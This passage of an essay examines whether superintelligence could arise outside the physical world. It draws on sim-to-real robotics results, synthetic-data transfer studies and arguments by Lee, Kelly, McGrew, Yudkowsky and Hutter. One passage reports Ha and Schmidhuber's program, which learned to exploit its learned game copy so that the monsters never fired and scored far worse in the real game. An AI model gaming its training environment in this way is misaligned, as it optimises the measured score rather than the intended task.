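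Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found the largest gains using *Reasoning Gym*, a library of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on algorithmic tasks, which involve searching, optimising and following procedures, and tested it on other subjects. Its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9%, and its geometry score rose from 0.8% to 23.2%. The near-zero starting score in geometry suggests that the model could hardly produce an acceptable answer at first, so some of that gain may have come from learning how to present one.

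Transfer was sometimes negative. Training on games lowered the model's score on visual pattern puzzles by 2.2 points, and training on logic lowered its score on games by 0.8 points. The benefit also depended on the model. After training on the library's mathematics tasks, one model gained 9.7 points on a standard mathematics test, while another of about the same size gained 1.1. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li et al., 2025) separately compared mathematics, coding and puzzles, and found that reinforcement learning on mathematics could impair coding, although people tend to think of the two as closely related.

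All these models had already read about algebra and expected value, so the games may have trained them to use methods they already knew more than they taught new ones. In the SPIRAL experiments, a model already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from getting a model to use what it knew. AlphaGo learned only Go, and its skill did not extend beyond the game. Learning to use a known method still counts as transfer, because playing the game improves the model's mathematics. But these results are weak evidence about sealed-off minds like those in Chalmers's virtual world, because such minds would have no human mathematics to draw on.

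### Learning ability and knowledge

Cowsik and colleagues suggest a formula that separates what an invented world can supply from what it can't. They write a model's prediction loss on real data as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and N is the number of weights. D_c is the amount of information the model has about the particular world that produced the data, such as which city is the capital of France. D_u is how much it has learned of the patterns that many worlds share, such as repetition and nesting. The other letters are constants, and α, β and γ are positive. In their experiment D_c never changed, because the training data contained nothing from our world, so with a given number of weights only the last term could shrink. It shrank at a rate comparable to that of models trained on real data. They cautiously suggest that a good part of what ordinary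 models gain from more data may also come from learning these shared patterns.

The formula is a proposal, and nobody has measured its two quantities separately. But it fits most of the results with automata, brackets and invented tables, where models transferred ways of finding patterns and then needed real data to learn facts about the real world. Cowsik and colleagues write that "facts about a particular world must ultimately enter through interaction with that world". This supports only the weakest form of the physical-only claim, that somebody must have had contact with the physical world, because the automaton-trained models got such facts from text.

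A law of nature falls between the two kinds of information, because it belongs to a particular world but can be applied to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model would learn such a law. They trained it on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. The researchers then trained it further to predict the forces and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

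The model was tested in the same world it was trained in, with the same gravity, and only the question was new. Apparently it had learned many ways to continue particular orbits rather than one law that explained them all. This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' proof that a capable agent must have a world model, because the proof is about agents that can pursue many different goals, and this model had been trained on only one task.

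A program from the frictionless world might likewise predict every sliding block there without having learned a general law of motion. If it had learned such a law, it would only have to add a term for friction, but if it had only a large collection of rules of thumb about blocks, it would have nowhere to add that term and might have to learn about cups, plates and chairs one at a time. Its predictions in the frictionless world could be equally accurate either way, so its developers would have to test it on new kinds of question before using it elsewhere.

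## Robots trained in simulation and used in the physical world

Many robots learn a skill in a simulated world and then use it in the physical one, which directly tests both the failed-transfer claim and the rich-simulation claim. Engineers train robots this way because simulated practice is fast and breaks nothing. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the chip company Nvidia ran thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. Their program learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and then worked on a physical robot.

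Control programs trained in simulation often perform worse on physical robots. A program that never lets a simulated robot stumble may let a real one fall within seconds because of differences between the simulator and the physical world, known as the reality gap.

### What simulators get wrong

Friction is the simplest source of error. Suppose a robot slides a cup along a table and releases it at half a metre per second. The cup stops after 4.2 cm if the coefficient of friction is 0.3, but after 3.2 cm if it is 0.4. That centimetre matters a lot if the cup has to stop under the spout of a coffee machine, but hardly at all if it only has to stay on the table.

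Contact is harder to simulate. When two hard objects touch, the forces between them can change in a fraction of a millisecond. A simulator advances time in steps, so it has to approximate what happens in between. Many simulators let objects sink slightly into each other and then push them apart. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) notes that several common simulators don't conserve energy or momentum, and that engineers often have to tune contact properties by hand.

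Real machines are also slow and imprecise. A simulated motor may deliver exactly the requested force at once, whereas a real one has slack in its gears and depends on a battery that runs down. A camera image is slightly out of date by the time a program acts on it, and during a 40-millisecond delay a drone flying at 100 km/h travels 1.1 metres. Sensors add random noise and also make systematic errors. A depth camera can miss a drinking glass or register tall grass as solid ground.

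Simulators also leave some things out entirely, such as a cable that tugs on the arm or a person who walks past. If the simulated friction is wrong, engineers can measure the real friction or try many values, but they can't do either for a cable they forgot to include.

### Measuring the robot and adding noise

Engineers can correct a simulator by measuring the real system. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich did this for the robot ANYmal, whose springy motors were too complicated to describe well with equations. They recorded the real motors for less than four minutes, trained a small neural network to predict the force each motor would produce, and added the network to the simulator.

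A simulator built from measurements of a robot can still produce less reliable controllers if it has too little or too much noise. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey at the University of Sussex built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about the size of a hockey puck, from measurements of its wheels and light sensors. They used simulated evolution to produce controllers that avoided obstacles or drove towards a light, with no noise in the simulator, about as much as they had measured, or twice as much. Controllers evolved with realistic noise behaved almost the same on the real robot as in simulation, but those evolved with either of the other settings were less reliable. Evolution can favour controllers that depend on perfectly repeatable readings when there is no noise, or on the noise itself when there is too much.

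Domain randomisation extends this idea from sensor noise to nearly everything in the simulator. The roboticist Eric Jang (2021) contrasts it with the other main approach, in which engineers build an adapter that makes simulated sensor readings look real. With randomisation, engineers leave the simulator crude but vary it so much that reality looks like one more variation.

In 2018, OpenAI used simulation to train a human-like robot hand to turn a block to one requested position after another. The developers varied the simulated block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the motors, the colours and the lighting. After about 100 years of simulated practice, the physical hand typically managed 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. When the developers trained it without the variations, it typically managed none.

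In 2019 the same hand manipulated a Rubik's cube. This time an algorithm set the amount of variation in the simulation instead of the developers. Training started in a single simulated world, and the algorithm widened the range of a property, such as the size of the cube, whenever the program did well at the edge of the current range. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble needed 15 turns, and in 20% when it needed the maximum of 26. These figures come from ten attempts. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the program had learned only how to handle the cube. The hand could still manipulate the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, conditions they had not simulated.

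### Adjusting on the real robot

The cube-turning program had a memory. After a disturbance, it slowed down and then regained its speed over the next few turns, although its weights did not change. Chen, Hu and Jin's analysis would lead us to expect this from a policy that can identify which world it is in.

Ashish Kumar and colleagues built this kind of adjustment into a small four-legged robot in 2021. During training, the simulator gave the walking program a compressed description of hidden conditions such as friction and load. A separate network learned to estimate that description from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands, because a leg that slips moves differently from one that grips. On the physical robot, the walking program used this estimate in place of the simulator's description. The robot had never practised on a real surface, but it crossed sand, mud and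 tall grass without a failure. It got down a set of steps on a hiking trail in only 70% of attempts.

Others go back and forth between the simulator and the physical world. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone called Swift in simulation, flew it briefly on the real track, and recorded where its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added these errors to the simulator and trained Swift further. In 2023 Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and flew the fastest race. Part of its advantage was that it reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for the pilots. But it couldn't resume a race after a crash, as the humans sometimes could, and it relied on the track looking much as it had when the researchers collected their data.

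In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, with a single camera and a neural network that controlled the motors directly, also beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. That year Tairan He and colleagues taught a humanoid robot to copy athletes' jumps and kicks. They trained it in simulation, recorded the physical robot's errors in movement, and trained a correction that made the simulator reproduce them. The robot then practised in the corrected simulator.

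### Walking in the mountains and driving on recorded roads

The best results with walking robots show how well training in simulation can transfer to the outdoors. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues had the robot ANYmal complete a hike in the Swiss mountains in just over an hour, about the time listed on the signs for people. During training, they had deliberately added errors to the robot's map of the ground ahead. The program learned to use the map when it matched the feedback from the legs and to ignore it otherwise, so the robot could step through snow or grass that the map showed as solid ground.

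Driving is harder to assess because the most striking result didn't involve a physical car. In early 2025, researchers at Apple trained a driving program called Gigaflow on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, with no examples of human driving. Every other driver in the simulation was a copy of the same program with different settings. On three established tests, including some built from recordings of real streets, Gigaflow beat earlier programs, many of which had learned from human drivers. So a program can learn to interact with other drivers without human examples. However, the simulator supplied the positions of nearby cars directly, while a real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors.

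Companies with self-driving cars on the road use both real and simulated driving. By early 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. People outside the company can't easily tell how much of the cars' skill comes from each.

### Picking things up

Robots that handle objects took longer to benefit from simulation, and for years most researchers assumed that the best training was a person steering the real robot through the task. *CyberDemo* (Wang, 2024) challenged this assumption. People demonstrated tasks in a simulator, and the researchers made many variations of each demonstration by changing the lighting, camera angle and objects. Programs trained on these variations did better on a real robot hand than programs trained on real demonstrations. One could turn valves with four or five handles, though people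 had demonstrated only on a valve with three.

*Real2Render2Real* describes a way to train robots without simulating physical forces. The method takes a phone scan of an object and a single video of a person moving it, then renders thousands of pictures of a robot moving the object in slightly different ways. Programs trained on these pictures did about as well as programs trained on 150 demonstrations with the real robot. This suggests that for some tasks the robot mainly has to learn where things are and where they should go, and can do so without training on simulated forces.

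In 2026, the Allen Institute for AI introduced MolmoBot, a robot model trained on 1.8 million simulated demonstrations and no real ones. Without further training, it successfully picked up and placed objects on real tables in 79.2% of attempts. π0.5, a leading model trained on a large amount of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%.

Most developers mix simulated and real data. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues found in 2025 that adding simulated demonstrations improved real-world performance by an average of 38%, even when the simulated scenes looked noticeably different from the real ones. Adam Wei and colleagues studied a single task, pushing an object across a table, in more than 1,000 real trials. Simulated data helped most when real data was scarce. Adding more simulated data eventually stopped improving performance, and only more real data raised that limit. For tasks like this one, accurate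 physics seemed to matter more than realistic images.

### Worlds that a network has learned

Developers can train a network to predict the next camera image from recent images and the robot's actions, instead of writing down the laws of motion. A program can then practise inside this network, called a world model. Engineers don't have to anticipate effects such as a cable tugging on the arm, provided they appear in the training recordings.

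A program may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program in a learned copy of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is how long the player survives. The program found a way of moving that kept the copy's monsters from firing. It scored 2,086 in the copy but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. When the researchers made the copy more unpredictable, the program scored 918 in the copy and 1,092 in the real game. As with Jakobi's robots, noise removed the regularities that existed only in the simulator.

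By 2025 these models were good enough to generate training data for robots. Nvidia's DreamGen starts with a general video model and trains it further on recordings of one robot. Developers then give the model a picture of a scene and an instruction, such as "water the plant", and it generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. Another network works out which motor commands would have produced the movements, and the robot trains on the videos and commands together. A humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours this way, although people had demonstrated only one task to it, picking up and putting down objects, in one room.

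Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it for a few minutes. The company has used these worlds to test and train SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games with a simulated keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 could follow instructions in newly generated worlds and improved with practice there. This is transfer between artificial worlds, since SIMA 2 has no physical body. Genie 3's worlds also allow only a limited range of actions. Waymo has since built a driving simulator on Genie 3 that produces camera images and laser scans. It can simulate events that Waymo's cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado.

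### The car parts at Mercedes-Benz

A larger commercial test came in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Humanoid robots used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets out of jumbled bins and place them in trays in the order required for assembly. A separate model kept track of the workflow. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

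*Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model, Gemini 4 Argon, generated thousands of simulated trials and digital copies of the workplaces to make up for the shortage of recordings of hands gripping things. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) adds that Argon based the simulated data on real scenes and analysed the robots' failures.

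Neither account gives the simulated share of the training, which may well have been less than half. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on the first model in the series, describes training on varied robot actions, including thousands of hours of people steering real robots. The 96% is good evidence that robots can do factory work, but it is weak evidence of how much the simulation helped without a comparison between versions trained with and without the simulated trials.

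The figure is also hard to interpret. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) says Google did not disclose how many attempts there were, how long they took or how fast the line moved. Abel notes that a human worker makes practically no mistakes at this job. If the 96% applies to each bracket and mistakes are independent, a robot would fill a tray of 25 brackets without an error only 36% of the time.

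### Wooldridge, Chen and Levine

In 2022 the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge argued that contemporary AI lacked contact with the world. Large models such as GPT-3 were disembodied, he wrote, and this limited both what they had learned and what they could do. This was a fair description at the time. Since then developers have built robot controllers from the same kind of model, and general-purpose models can steer robots themselves, though unreliably. Wooldridge could answer that these systems improved because developers gave them pictures and robot recordings, which is roughly what he thought was missing. The later results therefore count more against his pessimism about this kind of model than against his account of what it lacked.

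Boyuan Chen, a roboticist at Duke University, is sceptical of robots that developers train first and only later introduce to the physical world, according to the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Can Intelligence Be Separated From the Body?* In Jordan News' *Can intelligence be separated from the body?*, a report on robots controlled by language models, he argues that any animal's mind is inseparable from what its body does.

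For particular skills, the walking robots seem to be evidence against Chen's view. Kumar's robot was trained entirely in simulation and coped with mud as soon as it was used in the physical world. Robots can also learn to walk without a simulator. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues put the same model of robot on its back in a laboratory, and it learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. But Chen was talking about crucial aspects of human intelligence, and a robot can hike up a mountain without understanding why a person would want to. Nobody has tested his view, which would require comparing two broadly capable robots given the same amount of training in a different order.

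The most detailed objection comes from Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, which makes π0.5, so his company has bet on real robot data. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine considers three substitutes for such data: simulation, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that people use to record demonstrations. He argues that each helps only with behaviour that works on the real robot, that the substitute can produce, and that the model can't distinguish from real robot data. Better models can distinguish more, so less behaviour meets all three conditions. Developers can hide the differences, for example by blurring the pictures, but this also hides information that the robot could have used. Levine therefore wants substitutes to supplement real data, not replace it.

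Levine made a related argument when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why robots don't learn from simulators as well as pilots do. He replied that a pilot in a flight simulator is trying to get good at flying real aeroplanes, and knows that passengers will eventually depend on that skill. A model trained on both simulated and real data has no such goal, he said, and learns the simulator as one more task. He expects simulation to become more useful once a model has learned about the world from real data, as happened with synthetic text for language models.

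Wei and colleagues tested a claim close to the one about noticing differences, and found that their best programs learned to tell simulated pictures from real ones and that some visible difference between the two even helped. A program that can tell the two apart can apparently use different movements in each while still sharing what they have in common. Robot models trained on more varied data have also come to represent videos of people and recordings of robots more similarly, without developers forcing them to. Both findings suggest that better models might make more use of substitutes for real data, whereas Levine expects them to make less. MolmoBot is evidence against the weaker claim that real data is indispensable, at least for picking things up.

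Some results also support Levine. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that when its robots learned from people's corrections and from their own attempts at jobs such as making espresso, they got through more than twice as much of the hardest work and failed about half as often. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine proposed that robots keep improving on the job in this way throughout their working lives. The levelling off that Wei's team found is also what one would expect if a simulator contains only part of what a robot needs to know.

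He told Patel that invented experience lets a program rehearse, but that "information about the world needs to get injected into the system" somehow. Engineers used to supply that information by writing equations, and now they increasingly do it by training a world model on recordings. His point is hard to dispute, but it supports only the weakest form of the claim that superintelligence could arise only in the physical world, because the engineers can have the contact with the world instead of the robot. The similar point Cowsik and colleagues made about facts also supports only that weakest form.

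### Why walking transfers better than screwing in a light bulb

Across these results, skills transfer best when a small error does little harm. A walking robot that puts its foot two centimetres from the planned spot usually takes a different next step, and even a fall may delay it only a few seconds. In terms of the simulation lemma, it can recover. It also touches its surroundings mostly with four feet on one surface, and its makers know its body well. A drone in flight touches only air, so engineers can find most of the simulator's errors from a few short flights.

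Robot hands have to handle objects their makers have never measured, touching them at many points at once, and often only one outcome is right. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the scores of the model that preceded Gemini Robotics 2.5. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. The bulb, the hand and the friction are much the same in both tasks, but to screw a bulb in, the robot has to line up the threads first, whereas a bulb already in its socket is held in line. The robot closed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and managed a dustpan in 32%. These scores don't isolate the effect of simulation, since Google trained the model on real data too, but they show which tasks tolerate errors. Small errors in how a simulator models contact would presumably do the most damage in tasks that tolerate them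 least.

Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid bracket's position and orientation, but a plastic bag can fold in endless ways, and each fold changes how it will fold next.

Vision is a separate difficulty. In 2025 a humanoid trained partly in simulation kept up a table tennis rally of 106 shots with a person, but cameras around the room tracked the ball for it. Gigaflow likewise received the positions of other cars. Some of the most impressive skills learned in simulation therefore depend on arranging the physical world to give the robot the same tidy inputs it had in training.

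A small amount of real experience can help a model adapt to a new robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a smaller version of the model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. The model evidently retains most of what it had learned when it moves to a new body, although this isn't zero-shot transfer.

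### Copies of our own world

All these simulators were modeled on our world. Jakobi measured a Khepera robot, Hwangbo recorded ANYmal's motors, and Genie 3 and DreamGen learned from videos of things that obey ordinary physics. Gigaflow's traffic was invented, but its roads and cars resembled real ones. The results support the rich-simulation claim for a fair number of skills, and they show that a simulation can be surprisingly rough and still work. They are not evidence that a mind from a world with different physical laws would cope in ours.

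Domain randomisation comes closest to such a test. OpenAI's robot hand was trained in simulations where gravity was slightly too strong or pulled slightly sideways, and none of them matched the real world exactly. But the designers centred the variations on the true values, so the simulations stayed close to real conditions. The frictionless world would be well outside any range they tried. A legged robot there couldn't push itself forward, because its feet would slide back as fast as it moved them, so a program trained only in that world would never have taken a step before being transferred to ours.

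## Arguments over whether superintelligence needs the physical world

Failures in simulators can't establish that superintelligence needs the physical world, so people who claim it does rely on more general arguments. They often mean different things by the claim.

### Four versions of the claim

The least interesting version of the claim that superintelligence needs the physical world is that computers are physical. A mind in a simulation would still run on chips that need electricity and cooling. This is true of all software, and it doesn't restrict what the mind could learn from.

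Another version is that a superintelligence must learn from data that originally came from the physical world, although it need not collect the data itself. Language models meet this condition because they learn from human writing, but a program trained only on cellular automata would not.

Under the stricter, experimental version, a mind has to act in the world, not just read about it, and observe the results, as the walking kittens did in Held and Hein's carousel.

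In the practical version of the argument, a perfect simulation could replace the physical world, but no one could build one. It might need too much computing power, or its makers might first have to measure everything they wanted to include.

The data version is almost certainly true on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because many of the things that interest people depend on facts about our world. But a mind might become extraordinarily good at reasoning in a sealed virtual world and then learn those facts by spending a week reading an encyclopaedia. The main disagreement is over how much of its ability it could develop before it learned them.

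### Whether the data has to come from our world

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, defends part of the practical version. He argues that simulation "isn't an alternative to collecting data from the real world", because nobody can make a realistic simulation without that data. One of his readers expected a superintelligence to run much better simulations than human engineers do, but agreed that it would still need outside data to build them.

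Lee is right about simulations that have to match a particular part of our world. Engineers had to record ANYmal's motors before they could simulate them well. But the Game of Life required no measurements, because Conway could choose any rules. Lee's argument therefore leaves open whether a mind could become superintelligent in a made-up world.

One of Lee's readers suggested that a language model could play the part of the world for another AI, like the game master in a role-playing game. Someone in the same discussion replied that the second AI couldn't learn more about the world this way than the first one knew, but could practise and think through the implications. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, and good play follows from them, so AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero could learn without any human games. A sealed-off mind couldn't work out the capital of France in the same way,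 because the answer doesn't follow from anything it could know.

Some people go further and argue that even mathematics and programming depend on experience of the physical world. They point out that storing a value in a computer's memory is like putting something in a drawer, and a queue of tasks is like a queue of people. The lines in diagrams of magnetic fields come from patterns that Michael Faraday saw in iron filings. On this view, an AI without sensory experience could never be inventive in these subjects, though watching videos might provide enough experience.

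This is a plausible account of how humans acquired their concepts, but it doesn't show that there is no other way. A program in the frictionless world could also put blocks in a queue. At most, the argument shows that a mind needs some world with things in it. Even that may be too strong, since Cowsik and colleagues' predictor learned addition from a few examples after training only on the output of invented programs. AI models have also proved theorems that had been open for decades, but they had learned from human text and pictures, so their success doesn't settle the question.

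### Whether a mind has to experiment

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI was nearing the limit of what it could learn from human data. They expected future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. To explain why, they imagined training models to imitate human reasoning from different periods. A model from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to get from each way of thinking to the next, and a model that only imitated its contemporaries would have kept thinking as they did.

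However, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, did not learn from a physical environment. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton count what an agent does on a computer as "experience", so their argument supports learning from an environment that responds to the agent, whether or not that environment is physical. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but somebody has to observe our world to find out which laws of physics it obeys.

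Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, defends the experimental version in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. Like Chollet, he denies that human intelligence is general. He criticises "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, arguing that an intelligence that never experiments "can have thoughts but not results". In his view, no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, and physicists 1,000 times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

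Kelly overstates this. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein explained the difference with general relativity in 1915, more than 50 years after the crucial data became available. Nobody knows how many other discoveries people could make from data they already have. But thinking alone can't decide between theories that fit all the existing data equally well, and physicists needed new observations to test Einstein's theory against its rivals.

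Kelly also argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that everything real makes some difference. This is true, but the difference may be too small to matter. Computers take only seconds to predict eclipses centuries ahead, although they ignore nearly everything about the Moon except its size and motion. Cells are harder to simulate because biologists don't yet know which details they can ignore. To find out, they have to compare their models with real cells, which take days or months to grow.

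### Chips, laboratories and bulldozers

Kelly thinks building better minds also takes trial and error. He is probably right, but researchers can run most trials of a new AI method on computers. Any physical limits that slow this work are mostly limits on the computers themselves.

According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argued in November 2026 that real superintelligence is impossible if the technology stays confined to the digital world. He was replying to a popular calculation about AI that does AI research, which predicts that progress will double in speed if AI automates 50% of the work, and become 10 times faster at 90% and 100 times faster at 99%. McGrew says this is wrong because researchers aren't what is scarce. When he was at OpenAI in 2024, the company's progress depended on how many chips it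 had rather than how many engineers.

McGrew estimates that AI developers currently use their chips at about 35% of the best possible efficiency for making new discoveries. Fully automated researchers might raise this to 90%, a gain of about 2.6 times. He compares that gain to the step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its later reasoning model o3. But going from 90% to 99% would add only another 10%, and then developers would again be waiting for more chips.

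This calculation treats the best possible efficiency as fixed, but a better training method can raise the most anyone can get out of a chip. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, less than outsiders had assumed. McCandlish also said computing power remains essential, and McGrew could reply that researchers need chips to find the algorithms. McGrew has a commercial interest in this debate because his company, Arda, automates factories.

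Even if he is right about chips, it doesn't follow that a mind needs contact with the physical world. A mind sealed inside a virtual world would need chips too, so a shortage would also limit how quickly its makers could improve it.

McGrew's other examples are about what happens after a mind becomes superintelligent. It might be able to design a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy. But building one would require bulldozers to clear the site, a factory to make those bulldozers, and existing bulldozers to build the factory.

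### Becoming superintelligent and changing the world

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, separates two questions that people often treat as one: how capable AI would become once it automated AI research, and how long particular technologies would then take to build. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would quickly far surpass human experts, but complains that almost nobody has worked on the second question. It proposes that researchers pick a technology, such as a self-copying space probe, assume some number of AI workers with particular abilities, and estimate how long they would take to build it.

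Calculation alone can sometimes show that a technology is possible long before anyone builds it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out, without launching anything, that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space. A rocket first got there 41 years later, and other people had to build it. Epoch AI, which gives this example, admits that it chose its examples from the successes.

Lee accepts that AI may soon surpass human intelligence and mainly doubts how much it could then do. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who guess that a superintelligence would take less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee thinks computers' decades of dominance in chess have misled people about what intelligence can achieve elsewhere, because chess has simple rules and both players can see the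 whole board. Living things, wars and elections may be too complex for any intelligence to predict, so a superintelligence, like people, would have to try things and wait for the results. Lee notes that Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about evolution when they argue that nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail.

Needing experiments wouldn't stop a mind from being superintelligent, because human scientists need them too. A fair comparison would give the AI and the human scientists the same laboratory. If the AI found a cure in 20 experiments and the humans needed 2,000, the AI would be far better at medicine, even though it still had to wait for the cells to grow. Silver and Sutton expect such waits to slow the improvement of AI itself, which they see as a possible safety benefit.

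### How much a mind could learn from a little data

Yudkowsky also holds that a superintelligence would need very little contact with the world to understand it. In a story from 2008, he imagined an Earth where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Over a month and a half, the changes add up to about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. Physicists work out that the grid could be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and from the small movements between them the physicists infer the other universe's laws of motion well enough to predict the fifth picture almost exactly.

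In this story, people with only human intelligence successfully apply it across worlds with different laws. Yudkowsky concluded that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

In theory, such inferences could require very little data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 20 bits could be enough to pick out one of a million equally likely theories. A single webcam picture has millions of bits, although most of them are redundant.

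But the bits are useful only if they depend on which theory is true. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the motion of a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. The video would look the same whether Newton or Einstein was right. An ideal reasoner could still consider relativity, but only because it had listed every simple theory in advance, as Solomonoff induction does. No real computer can do this.

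Readers of the story raised other objections. One noted that a video of a falling rock probably contains nothing anyone could use to deduce human psychology. Another pointed out that the story's physicists had grown up in a rich world before the stars began to flicker. If they had only ever experienced flickering stars, they might never have developed minds that could analyse them.

Laws of physics are also an especially favourable example for Yudkowsky's argument because they are short. The human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, and nobody could deduce it from the laws of physics, since countless other genomes would obey the same laws. A superintelligence might infer gravity from a video, but it would need someone's measurements to learn the genome. So even if Yudkowsky is right, the data version of the physical-only claim still stands, though a webcam and a few good databases might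 provide all the data it requires.

### A society inside a computer

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes how intelligence might keep growing inside a virtual world. Hutter imagines something like the online world Second Life, with scans of human brains as its first inhabitants. They compete for computing power, and those that are best at getting and using it spread while the others die out. If each inhabitant gets more and more computing power, Hutter expects this competition to push them all towards AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence he and Legg proposed.

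The rules of the virtual world limit how intelligent its inhabitants can usefully become. If they did nothing but play noughts and crosses, they would soon play perfectly, and any further intelligence would be useless. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impossible amount of computing, so players could go on improving. A virtual world meant to produce superintelligence therefore has to contain problems that stay hard. The inhabitants might provide these for one another, since an opponent who improves becomes harder to beat.

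The effect of extra computing power also depends on how the makers use it. If they speed up the whole world evenly, the inhabitants won't notice unless they can see our world, which would appear to slow down. If the makers only add more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. With a fixed amount of computing power, Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible, even if the inhabitants find better algorithms. In his account, as in McGrew's, growth therefore depends on physical factories that produce more computers.

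The inhabitants of a world run by a program could copy objects freely and direct their own evolution, which are both harder for us. But they could not discover new physics, and if they knew the program, they would already have their theory of everything. Such a society might be brilliant at everything except finding out how an unfamiliar world works, which it would need to do if it came to ours.

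Hutter doubts that people outside such a society would recognise what was happening inside it. At first they could record events and replay them slowly. But an advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. This may be too pessimistic, because people don't have to understand a society's messages to test it. They could send in a 300-digit number, ask for its factors, and check the answer by multiplying. They would need a shared way of writing numbers and an inhabitant willing to reply. Even then, a correct answer wouldn't show whether the inhabitant could do a physical task such as loading a dishwasher.

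Hutter assumes that a computer could in principle calculate everything in nature, including human minds, but doesn't show this. If the first inhabitants of a virtual world are scans of human brains, much of their intelligence came from the physical world. A better test of the claim that superintelligence could only arise in the physical world would be a virtual world that starts with no intelligence, as the Earth did.

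### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Chalmers and others have argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers could probably produce it too, perhaps by simulating evolution. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them.

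How much this weakens the argument depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. One proposed rule, the self-indication assumption, favours theories that imply more observers, so it supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom find that, under the main alternatives, the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being extraordinarily hard to evolve, although it rules out many specific reasons why it might be. They conclude that evolution should still make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

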